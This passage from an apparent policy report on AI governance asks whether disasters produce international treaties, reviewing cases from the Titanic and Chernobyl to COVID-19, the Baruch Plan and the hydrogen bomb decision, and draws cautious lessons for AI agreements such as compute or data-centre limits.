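
CNAS found that each Cold War treaty made the next more likely, which fits this sequence at least as well as the idea that crises drove it. Officials from the arms control agency that Kennedy created in 1961, before the missile crisis, were prominent in the NPT talks. The NPT then committed the superpowers to negotiate about their own weapons. But the sequence alone doesn't prove that one agreement caused the next, and relations between the superpowers were improving for other reasons.

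### The nuclear analogy in writing about AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some propose an AI version of the IAEA, and others propose controlling advanced chips the way suppliers control nuclear material. Critics reply that AI has uses throughout the economy and is hard to detect, that private companies build it, and that people disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz answers that even a loose analogy can supply concepts, show what is unlikely to work, and make ambitious ideas respectable, as the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy has done for some writers.

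This defence works for warnings and ideas, but not for using 1962 to predict that a frightening AI incident will lead to limits, because that prediction depends on the crisis having caused the test ban. The nuclear record supports a narrower prediction, that a near miss can quickly produce a better way to communicate.

The most useful precedent may be how the test-ban negotiators handled inspections. After years of deadlock, they banned only the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Training an AI system sends no debris across borders, so negotiators would need something else they could observe from a distance, most obviously large data centres or chip shipments. But the partial ban allowed the superpowers to move their tests underground and continue them for three decades. Kennedy had won the support of his military chiefs by promising an aggressive underground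 programme. Kimball and Boese add that the end of visible fallout reduced public pressure for a complete ban. A limit on the largest data centres could similarly push training into smaller ones while persuading the public that governments had dealt with the problem.

Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean. The history especially supports their point about spread. Kennedy wanted the test ban mainly to restrain China, and the NPT and the supplier guidelines also mostly restricted other countries. The United States and China might find it comparatively easy to agree on keeping dangerous AI systems away from third parties. A substantive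 AI agreement would also have to limit their own systems, and the closest precedent for that is SALT I, which came almost ten years after the Cuban missile crisis.

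## Accidents, ozone loss and epidemics that led to treaties

Civil disasters are better evidence that shocks produce treaties than the Cuban missile crisis, which contributed less to the test ban than people often suppose. Governments agreed on binding rules within three years of a shipwreck, an oil spill, the discovery of a hole in the ozone layer and an epidemic, and within five months of a reactor explosion. In each case they built on existing rules or institutions.

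### The *Titanic*

The British liner *Titanic* hit an iceberg in the North Atlantic late on 14 April 1912 and sank in under three hours. About 1,500 of the roughly 2,200 people aboard died, including Britons, Americans and emigrants from much of Europe. The lifeboats had room for 1,178 people, which was more than British law required. The rules dated from 1894 and required no more boats for the *Titanic*, at about 46,000 tons, than for a ship of 10,000 tons.

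Maritime states already had common rules for avoiding collisions and for using radio at sea, but each decided for itself how many lifeboats its ships needed. Lord Mersey, who led the British inquiry, recommended an international conference and presided when 13 countries met in London in November 1913. On 20 January 1914 they signed a convention that required lifeboat space for everyone aboard, a constant radio watch on large ships and a shared ice patrol in the North Atlantic.

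The convention never entered into force, because the First World War began before its start date of July 1915. Several governments put parts of it into their own laws anyway, and the ice patrol has operated ever since, with wartime breaks. A new version followed in 1929, and today's safety-at-sea convention descends from it.

### The *Torrey Canyon*

On 18 March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* struck a reef off Cornwall with about 119,000 tonnes of crude oil aboard. The oil fouled beaches in Cornwall, Guernsey and Brittany and killed many thousands of seabirds. The British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, without being sure it had the right to. The ship lay outside British waters, flew the Liberian flag and belonged to a company in Bermuda, so it was also unclear whom Britain and France could sue.

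A 1954 treaty covered oil that ships discharged on purpose, but not accidents. The United Nations also had a small shipping agency, now the International Maritime Organization. Britain asked for an emergency session of the agency's council, which met that May and set lawyers to work. In November 1969 a conference in Brussels adopted two conventions. One lets a coastal state act against a foreign ship on the high seas if an accident threatens its coast with serious pollution. The other makes shipowners pay for oil damage up to a limit, with few exceptions, even if nobody proves they were at fault.

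Both took until 1975 to enter into force. A broader treaty on pollution from ships followed in 1973, but few states ratified it until governments amended it in 1978, after another series of tanker accidents. Large spills fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s. The treaties contributed to this decline, as did better navigation and double hulls, which the United States began to require after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

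### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Fallout spread across much of Europe, and the Soviet government kept quiet until workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. The Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people, according to The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics. Farmers in several other countries lost produce, and governments that did not know what had happened could not protect people in time.

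The Soviet Union's initial silence about the Chernobyl accident was probably legal. OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) finds no clear rule that obliged it to warn its neighbours. The IAEA had been working on mutual help after accidents since the late 1950s, but it gave up on a general treaty in the 1960s. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania revived the idea, the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands proposed drafting a convention. The agency's members expected that to take too long, so they settled for advisory guidelines, which the IAEA issued in 1984 and 1985.

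Some of the strongest support for a treaty came from governments that wanted to keep nuclear power. The Japan Times (2017) reported from declassified files that a secret Japanese plan dated 1 May 1986 combined a defence of nuclear energy with a system for sharing information about accidents. On 5 May, at a summit hosted by Japan, the G7 (1986) called for a convention "with the least possible delay", starting from the IAEA guidelines. The agency's director general, Hans Blix, went to Moscow and secured Soviet cooperation.

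On 21 May 1986 the IAEA's board decided to convene experts to draft two conventions. Experts from 62 states drafted both between 21 July and 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted them on 26 September, exactly five months after the Chernobyl explosion. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* calls this a speed record. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states and entered into force on 27 October. The assistance convention followed in February 1987, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*.

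### How much the guidelines supplied

The drafters took most of the notification convention's substance from IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), which American and Soviet experts helped to write. The guidelines advise states to report an actual or potential release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". Article 1 of the convention sets almost the same test, in similar words. Article 5 lists what a government must report, including the nature and time of the accident, the weather, the measurements taken and the protective steps planned. The guidelines contain nearly all of that list. They also recommend contact points that answer at any hour, which the convention requires.

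The guidelines were suggestions for neighbouring states that wanted to make their own arrangements, but the drafters made the convention binding and extended it to any state that the release may reach.

The assistance convention also drew on the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements*, published in 1984. Both, for example, put the requesting state in charge on its own territory and give foreign teams legal protection. Under the guidelines, no state had to ask for help or provide it. A draft by IAEA staff would have obliged states to use their "best endeavours" to help, but the government experts removed this requirement. Under the convention, a party that receives a request only has to decide promptly whether it can help and report its decision.

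Chernobyl therefore made governments willing to turn the guidelines into law, but it did little to make them accept more than the guidelines had contained. The guidelines made a quick agreement possible, but their weakest clause also went into the new convention. This clause, the test in Article 1, lets the country where the accident happens judge whether the release matters to other countries. Italy's expert objected in August 1986 and wanted states to report any significant release. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA point out that Soviet officials had denied any harmful release abroad, so the Soviet Union could probably have stayed silent even under the convention.

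The hardest argument was over nuclear weapons. Iran, Italy and others wanted the convention to cover all accidents, but the United States, citing national security, refused to include those involving weapons. The experts added an article under which states "may" report other nuclear accidents. The American, Soviet, British and Chinese experts indicated that their governments would report these voluntarily. The French expert would have preferred to cover every accident, but said that a state could withhold information that might endanger its security.

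By November 2005, 97 states had joined the notification convention and 94 had joined the assistance convention. Brazil made the first request for help in 1987. The warning system has worked less well when a government wanted to conceal a release. In autumn 2017, radioactive ruthenium drifted over Europe, and France's nuclear safety authority, ASN, noted at the time that no country had told the IAEA it was the source. Suspicion fell on a Russian reprocessing plant, which denied responsibility. The doses were harmless, so the country responsible could have argued that the release was too small to report.

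The Chernobyl accident led to "legally binding agreements", as the IAEA said on the fortieth anniversary, according to ANSA's *Chernobyl marked a turning point for nuclear safety* (2026). The agreements of 1986 covered warning and assistance but put no limits on how anyone built or ran a reactor. IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986), written for the session that adopted them, reaffirms that each country is responsible for the safety of its own plants. A binding convention on reactor safety came only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports.

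### The ozone hole

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so thinning it would cause more skin cancer and eye disease in every country, no matter which countries had released the CFCs.

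The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began treaty talks in 1982. The talks stalled over limits, because each side favoured a measure that would require little change from it. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted others to ban sprays as they had done, while the European Community, whose factories had plenty of spare capacity, wanted a cap on production capacity. The Vienna Convention, signed on 22 March 1985, obliged its members only to cooperate on research and exchange information. But the conference asked UNEP to arrange talks on a protocol to control CFCs, with 1987 as the target.

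On 16 May 1985, eight weeks after the Vienna Convention was adopted, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station in spring had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. The discovery of the ozone hole therefore explains neither the convention nor the decision to negotiate limits, since both came before the report.

The discovery of the ozone hole made the negotiations more urgent. UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, brokered compromises between governments. The Reagan administration, which usually opposed regulation, argued for deep cuts, and The Option Space gives much of the credit to Secretary of State George Shultz.

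The chemical industry had fought controls for a decade. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but dropped most of the work around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely. In September 1986 an alliance of American producers and users accepted the idea of an international limit, and DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. The Option Space overstates the case in saying that the company had already developed profitable alternatives, since the main substitute used in refrigerators did not go on sale until the early 1990s.

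DuPont had come to expect that it would profit from a limit on CFCs, because the limit would create a market for substitutes. The substitutes would cost more to make, and few customers would buy them while CFCs were cheap and legal. American companies also expected new restrictions at home, since environmental lawyers had sued the government to force it to act. If restrictions were coming anyway, the companies preferred a treaty that bound their European competitors too. An AI company that fears losing customers by slowing down alone might support an international limit for the same reason.

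Twenty-four states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Its members had to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then cut it to half the 1986 level by 1999, with ten extra years for developing countries. They also had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries outside the protocol, which made staying out expensive.

When governments signed, nobody had yet established what caused the ozone hole. Some scientists blamed winds or the solar cycle, and the research flights that found the chlorine were still under way. The negotiators relied mainly on models of gradual ozone loss worldwide. The hole probably had more influence on later decisions. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists blamed CFCs, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making them. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs entirely and set up a fund to help poorer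 countries comply.

Every UN member state has since ratified the Montreal Protocol, and use of ozone-depleting substances is down 98 per cent from 1990. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover by about 2066. The treaty also survived a serious breach. In 2018 researchers noticed from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after the discovery became public and China tightened enforcement.

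### SARS

A new respiratory disease, SARS, appeared in southern China in November 2002. The Chinese authorities told the World Health Organization (WHO) little about it until February 2003, and the WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. Travellers carried the disease to more than two dozen countries. It infected over 8,000 people and killed nearly 800 before health services contained it that summer.

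The International Health Regulations of 1969 required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China did not break them by failing to report SARS. The WHO's members had asked for a revision in 1995, but progress had been slow. In May 2003 they set up a group of governments to finish it. WHO officials, who had openly criticised China's secrecy, strongly supported the move.

WHO members adopted new regulations in May 2005. A government must now tell the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event may be an international health emergency, whatever the disease. The WHO can also follow up reports from other sources, which makes it harder for a government to hide an outbreak. The regulations bind every member that does not opt out by a deadline, so they took effect in June 2007 without waiting for dozens of ratifications.

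Mexico and the United States promptly reported a new strain of influenza in 2009. But the International Health Regulations do not penalize governments that fail to report outbreaks, and a prompt report does not guarantee a prompt response. The WHO was late in declaring the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014 an emergency, and COVID-19 tested the regulations far more severely.

### What the cases have in common

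The table counts months from when the event became widely known.

| Event | What existed beforehand | What governments agreed | Months to agreement | Months to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic*, April 1912 | National lifeboat rules; international rules on collisions and radio | Safety-at-sea convention, January 1914 | 21 | Never |
| *Torrey Canyon*, March 1967 | Treaty on deliberate oil discharges; UN shipping agency | Intervention and liability conventions, November 1969 | 32 | 98 and 99 |
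| Chernobyl, April 1986 | IAEA guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | Notification and assistance conventions, September 1986 | 5 | 6 and 10 |
| Ozone hole, May 1985 | Vienna Convention; plan to negotiate a protocol | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 28 | 44 |
| SARS, March 2003 | 1969 regulations; revision under way since 1995 | International Health Regulations, May 2005 | 26 | 51 |

Chernobyl led to treaties in five months, much faster than the other cases. Preparation explains only part of this speed, since the WHO had also started early and the ozone negotiators had a framework convention and a deadline. The Chernobyl conventions also required less of governments, which had to report accidents and respond to requests for help, while the Montreal Protocol required them to give up half their supply of a useful chemical. An AI agreement reached as quickly would probably be as modest as the Chernobyl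 conventions.

These treaties came about in much the same way. Specialists already knew of a gap in the rules, but governments had thought closing it less urgent than avoiding the cost or the loss of sovereignty. A disaster then harmed or threatened people in several countries, and governments had to explain in public why they had not acted. An official or government with the standing to call a meeting did so before attention faded. People who depended on the activity often wanted rules too, because they needed to restore confidence in it. Italy's expert, for example, told the 1986 meeting that his government would find it hard to go on developing nuclear power without public support.

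The Option Space reaches similar conclusions from some of the same cases. It lists conditions that help a shock lead to a treaty: an existing institution, a clear cause, harm across borders, compatible political interests and a ready solution. The ozone hole only partly fits these conditions, since governments signed a treaty before they knew what caused the hole. All five cases in this section ended in an agreement, so they cannot show how often such disasters fail to produce one.

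### Why AI is a harder case

None of these agreements limited anything that the parties thought their military standing depended on. The oil pollution conventions exempt warships. The Montreal Protocol did cover halons, which armed forces used to put out fires in tanks and aircraft, but switching to other extinguishers did not leave them weaker than their rivals. The Chernobyl accident happened in a civilian power station, and as soon as the talks that followed touched on weapons, the United States insisted on leaving weapons out.

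Negotiators could try the same exclusion for AI, by requiring governments to report serious accidents with commercial systems and leaving military ones to their discretion. This would probably be much harder to apply, because an army and a bank can use the same AI model, while a power reactor and a warhead are different objects. A government that wanted to hide an incident could say the system had a military use.

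Limits on training would also lack the commercial appeal of the ozone treaty, under which DuPont could expect to sell its customers a different refrigerant. An AI company that had to stop at a compute threshold would have no obvious replacement to sell, although it could still improve its products in other ways. A treaty could reassure the company that its rivals faced the same limit, but it would still lose the income it had hoped to earn from a larger system.

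## Crises without treaties, and treaties without crises

The five disasters that led to binding rules are easy to remember because of the treaties that followed. Other disasters, some far deadlier, led only to advice, a declaration or a treaty that few countries joined. Governments have also agreed on binding limits when nothing had gone badly wrong.

### Disasters that produced little law

On 28 March 1979, a cooling fault and operator errors caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. AI Impacts, a research group that keeps a list of warning events, describes the harm as too small to measure, but about 140,000 people left the area, according to The Option Space. American regulators tightened operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants. Most other governments sent observers or reviewed their own rules.

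The IAEA's guidelines grew out of the accident, so Ben Norman goes too far when he argues, in his analysis for The Option Space, that it exposed no gap in international law. But no foreign government had to explain fallout to its own voters, so there was little pressure for a treaty.

On the night of 2 December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. It killed thousands of people and injured hundreds of thousands. India and the United States both passed new safety laws in 1986. The International Labour Organization adopted a convention on major industrial accidents only in 1993. About twenty countries have ratified it, not including the United States.

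A tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan on 11 March 2011, and three reactors melted down. Regulators rated the accident at level 7, the top of the international scale, which only Chernobyl had reached before. By then nearly every country with nuclear power belonged to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the 1994 treaty under which governments review one another's reports. Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's safety standards and inspections by foreign experts compulsory. China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty, according to *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015).

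Switzerland tried again in December 2013 with a two-sentence amendment, which the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) reproduces. The first sentence said that nuclear plants should be designed to prevent accidents and avoid long-term contamination outside the site. The second applied the same objectives to existing plants, which was the expensive part. As Hibbs explains, European regulators had for years made owners upgrade old reactors, in electricity markets where owners could bear the cost. American owners faced more competition, and many of their reactors might have had to close.

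After a working group met eight times without reaching consensus, the parties instead adopted the non-binding Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety on 9 February 2015. It applies the Swiss objective to new plants but requires only "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements to existing ones. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, called the result a success in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. But in Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, he said that the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". His second assessment is more accurate, although the parties did agree to report on the new principles at their review meetings. The European Union, which did not need American consent, had already put a similar objective into its own law in 2014.

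The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in December 2013 killed more than 11,000 people. The International Health Regulations already required governments to be able to detect outbreaks and to report them, but many did neither properly. A review committee concluded in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2016) that the regulations needed no amendment and that governments should implement them. WHO's *Role of the IHR in the Ebola Outbreak and Response* records the main follow-up, a five-year plan for preparedness. If the committee was right, the lack of a new treaty was not a failure, because more promises would have done little for a country without laboratories.

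In June 2017, Russia's military released NotPetya, malware that scrambled the data on infected computers. It targeted Ukraine but spread to around 200,000 machines worldwide, according to CFR's *Cyber Week in Review* (2018). The shipping company Maersk alone lost about $300 million. Four days before the attack, UN talks among government experts on how international law applies in cyberspace collapsed. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* says that Cuba and, reportedly, Russia and China rejected the final text.

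The NotPetya cyberattack did not produce a treaty on such attacks. Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia in February 2018, and American sanctions followed. UN experts reached agreement again in 2021, but on voluntary norms. The UN convention on cybercrime, adopted in 2024, covers police cooperation against criminals, not attacks by armies.

### COVID-19 and the Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 killed many millions of people and disrupted life in nearly every country, but even a crisis this severe did not produce a treaty quickly. The WHO declared an international emergency in January 2020. In December 2021 its members decided to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and they finished the main text on 16 April 2025, after 13 formal rounds, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025). A committee approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the World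 Health Assembly, in which all WHO members sit, adopted it on 20 May.

The United States took no part in the vote. Trump had ordered officials to stop negotiating when he returned to office in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), and the country left the WHO a year later. *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (HHS, 2026) attributes the decision to the organisation's handling of the pandemic and of the question of the virus's origin. The pandemic that started the negotiations therefore also gave the world's largest economy a reason to leave them.

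Governments cannot sign or ratify the Pandemic Agreement until they adopt an annex on sharing pathogens, to which they deferred the hardest question. The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to take effect. Under the main text, participating drug companies would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they make during a pandemic, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025). In the annex, governments have to settle what the companies get in return and when their obligations begin.

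African governments want samples and data to stay with the countries or regions that supply them. Manufacturers would have to sign a contract to share the benefits before getting access, according to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026). The European Union has proposed a rival model. The African demand makes sense after a pandemic in which rich countries bought up most of the early vaccines. Governments drew different lessons from the same crisis, and each side is negotiating to avoid repeating its own bad experience.

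The Assembly was meant to adopt the annex in May 2026 but extended the talks by a year (Buder, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, 2026). In September, one of the original negotiators warned about delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026), while some delegations saw no reason to rush (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In November, governments repeated that they would finish by May 2027, more than seven years after the emergency began (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

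COVID-19 did produce some binding law sooner. In 2024 WHO members amended the International Health Regulations, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for states that had not opted out. The United States had rejected them that July, citing sovereignty (Arab News' *Trump pulls US from World Health pandemic reforms* (2025)).

### Treaties without a disaster

By the 1950s seven states claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The worst clash was a minor one in 1952, when Argentine troops fired over the heads of a British party. Scientists from twelve countries then worked there together during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, and the same twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. The treaty bans military bases and nuclear explosions, and it lets the main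 parties inspect any station at any time. The rival powers had therefore accepted a real limit, with a way of checking it, three years before the Cuban missile crisis.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon. No country had yet put a nuclear weapon in orbit. In October 1963, the superpowers had backed a UN resolution against doing so, and the treaty made that promise binding. An American nuclear test in space had damaged several satellites in 1962, but the Limited Test Ban Treaty had already banned such tests.

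Both treaties required the parties to give up fairly little. Antarctica had little military value, and missiles on the ground were more useful than bombs in orbit. The Soviet Union even kept a missile whose warhead would enter orbit but come down before completing a circuit, and American officials decided that testing it did not break the Outer Space Treaty. Norman mentions the two treaties only in passing and suspects that AI will be harder to limit in advance, because of commercial competition and the growing tendency to treat AI as a security matter. Even so, the treaties show that governments can act on a danger before it has appeared, at least when few of them have much to lose.

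### What a list of successes hides

The table sorts the cases by whether there was a disaster and whether there was an agreement. In cases with a disaster, an agreement counts only if it was binding and governments adopted it within five years to deal with the danger.

| | Binding agreement | No binding agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | *Titanic*, *Torrey Canyon*, Chernobyl, ozone hole, SARS | Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Fukushima, Ebola, NotPetya, COVID-19 |
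| No disaster | Antarctic Treaty, Outer Space Treaty, SALT I, Vienna Convention on ozone | A ban on making nuclear material for weapons, which the UN called for in 1993; most dangers in most years |

COVID-19 is hard to classify. The Pandemic Agreement missed the five-year limit by a few months and is still not open for signature, but COVID-19 would count as a crisis followed by an agreement if we included the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations. Bhopal would also count if the limit were ten years.

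Someone who studies only treaties sees only the left-hand column. Political scientists call this selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because they ended in a certain way and then looking for what came before. It can show how often a disaster preceded an agreement, but working out how often disasters lead to agreements also requires counting the disasters that didn't, which are in the top right-hand cell.

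The two figures can be very far apart. Suppose, in an invented example, that ten out of 100 serious accidents lead to a treaty within five years. Suppose also that there are 1,000 comparable five-year periods without an accident, and two of them produce a treaty. There are then twelve treaties, and

- the share of treaties that followed an accident is 10/12, or 83 per cent;
- the share of accidents that led to a treaty is 10/100, or 10 per cent;
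- the share of quiet periods that led to a treaty is 2/1,000, or 0.2 per cent.

Studying only the twelve treaties would suggest that accidents are almost essential, but nine out of ten accidents would not lead to a treaty. An accident would still make a treaty fifty times as likely as in a quiet period, assuming the periods were otherwise alike, so the failures in the table do not prove that disasters make no difference. Measuring that difference would also require filling in the bottom right-hand cell, for quiet periods without a treaty. This is nearly impossible because nobody keeps a list of treaties that governments never thought of writing.

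### Norman's five conditions

According to Norman, whether a shock leads to a treaty depends on five conditions: an existing institution, a clear cause, harm across borders, aligned political interests and a ready solution.

Chernobyl and Fukushima offer the best test of whether a crisis leads to a treaty, because they were alike in most other ways. Both were reactor accidents of the highest severity, and governments took both to the same agency. Governments adopted two conventions within five months of Chernobyl, but four years after Fukushima they had failed to adopt a two-sentence proposal.

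The IAEA existed in both 1986 and 2011, and by 2011 it also had a safety convention with regular meetings, so having an institution is not enough to produce a new treaty. Norman argues that without the agency, Cold War rivals would have spent months or years arguing over who should host the 1986 talks, which is plausible. But in the two shipwreck cases, agreement took longer when there was an agency. Governments needed 21 months to agree on a convention after the *Titanic* sank in 1912, when there was no international shipping agency. They needed 32 months after the *Torrey Canyon*, when there was one, though they also had a harder legal problem to solve.

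**Clear attribution.** Everyone soon knew which reactors had failed at Chernobyl and Fukushima, so attribution can't explain the difference. SARS and COVID-19 are a better comparison, because both were new coronaviruses that appeared in China, where the authorities played down their early spread. The origin of SARS never became a major diplomatic dispute. The origin of COVID-19 did, and the dispute helped drive the United States out of the WHO, but it isn't holding up the annex. NotPetya shows that clear attribution can fail to help produce a treaty when the culprit acted on purpose, since the treaty would need the consent of the government being blamed.

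**Harm across borders** does distinguish Chernobyl from Fukushima. Chernobyl contaminated much of Europe, whereas most of Fukushima's fallout blew over the Pacific and the worst damage on land was in Japan. Three Mile Island, which harmed no other country, fits the same pattern. But Ebola, NotPetya and COVID-19 all crossed borders, so this condition isn't sufficient either.

**Available solutions.** Drafters in 1986 could copy much of their text from the IAEA's guidelines. Switzerland also had a solution ready, similar to what European regulators were already applying, but American reactor owners could not afford it. If an "available" solution must be acceptable to every government that has to agree, this condition is hard to distinguish from political alignment.

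**Political alignment.** In 1986 the Soviet Union, its Western rivals and the nuclear industry all stood to gain from a warning system. In 2015 the countries with the most old reactors stood to lose a great deal from the Swiss amendment. This condition fits the two cases best, but it risks being circular, because the easiest evidence that governments' interests were aligned is that they signed. The evidence is better for Fukushima, because the United States, China and India rejected compulsory standards soon after the accident. An observer could have predicted trouble for the amendment years before the conference.

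The comparison is also flawed because governments were negotiating over different things, which none of the five conditions captures. In 1986 they were deciding whether to warn and help one another, and in 2015 they were deciding whether to rebuild or close power stations. After Chernobyl, they took until 1994 to agree on reactor safety, and they left out specific technical standards. The Swiss amendment would probably have failed in the summer of 1986 too. Much of the difference between the two outcomes therefore comes from what governments were trying to agree on rather than from the disasters.

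By 2011, governments had also filled the easy gaps with rules on warning and assistance. Similarly, Ebola struck after governments had rewritten the health regulations. This complicates CNAS's finding that one agreement makes the next more likely. Early agreements may build trust and expertise, but they can also settle the easy subjects and leave later negotiators with the harder ones.

### How far the cases can be trusted

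The table's eleven disasters are too few to establish which of the five conditions matter most, since each condition can be present or absent, which makes 32 possible combinations. The disasters also aren't independent. Three Mile Island led to the guidelines that negotiators used after Chernobyl, and Chernobyl led to the convention that Switzerland tried to amend after Fukushima.

Norman chose these cases by hand, picking well-documented ones that writers on AI often mention. This favours famous disasters and perhaps famous treaties. He calls the result "a rough map", not a predictive model. The table shows five successes in eleven cases, but this isn't a reliable success rate, because adding a few forgotten industrial accidents would lower it.

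A few cases can still refute a sweeping claim. COVID-19 disproves the idea that a sufficiently terrible event will produce a prompt treaty, and the Antarctic Treaty disproves the idea that rivals never accept inspections without a disaster. Chesterman's claim that major institutional change "requires crisis" holds only if "crisis" is defined broadly enough to include the Cold War as a whole.

A fairer count would start with a list of disasters compiled without regard to what followed. The international scale for nuclear accidents provides a short one. At least six accidents rate level 5 or higher: Kyshtym and Windscale in 1957, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Goiânia in 1987 and Fukushima. Only Chernobyl led to a treaty within a year. The Soviet Union kept Kyshtym, the third worst, secret for three decades, so other governments had no chance to respond.

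## When a technological shock starts a race

A reactor accident like Chernobyl mostly shows people the harm a technology can do. When a country or company suddenly does something new with a technology, people also learn how valuable it is. After the United States used atomic bombs in August 1945, the Soviet government very much wanted its own. A rival government may decide that it can't do without the new technology, and it may hurry simply because it suspects that others have reached the same conclusion.

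### The atomic bomb and the Baruch Plan

The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki led to some very ambitious proposals for international control. In March 1946 an American committee published the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which proposed an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) attributes the support for such a radical idea to fear of the bomb, the recent war and a campaign by scientists.

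Bernard Baruch, the financier President Harry Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations, made it tougher. He wanted "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days after Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to ban and destroy all atomic weapons first and consider enforcement afterwards, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

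Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only later. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have quit partway through after giving up very little. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed within three months of the treaty taking effect, before it had any reliable way to check on the Soviet Union. American officials were relying on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe, so they refused.

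At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the plan could not be adopted.

Better terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, the month of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. He approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, but only after the Americans had attacked the Soviet position for lacking one. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. The American stockpile grew from fewer than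 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than most American intelligence officials had expected. Truman's government then had to decide whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, which would be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

In October 1949, eight of the US government's scientific advisers met to consider a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. All eight opposed it, and six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally (General Advisory Committee, 1949). The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because a country that broke it would have to test its bomb, which others could probably detect,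 and the United States could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had.

The Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949) records that the five commissioners whom the scientists advised split three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb. Gordon Dean, one of the two in favor, argued that renouncing the weapon would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. He wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls and to build the bomb if that failed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that it "would be intolerable" if only the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building one.

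Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work would continue "until a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy is achieved" (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). His government had tried neither the pledge nor the secret approach.

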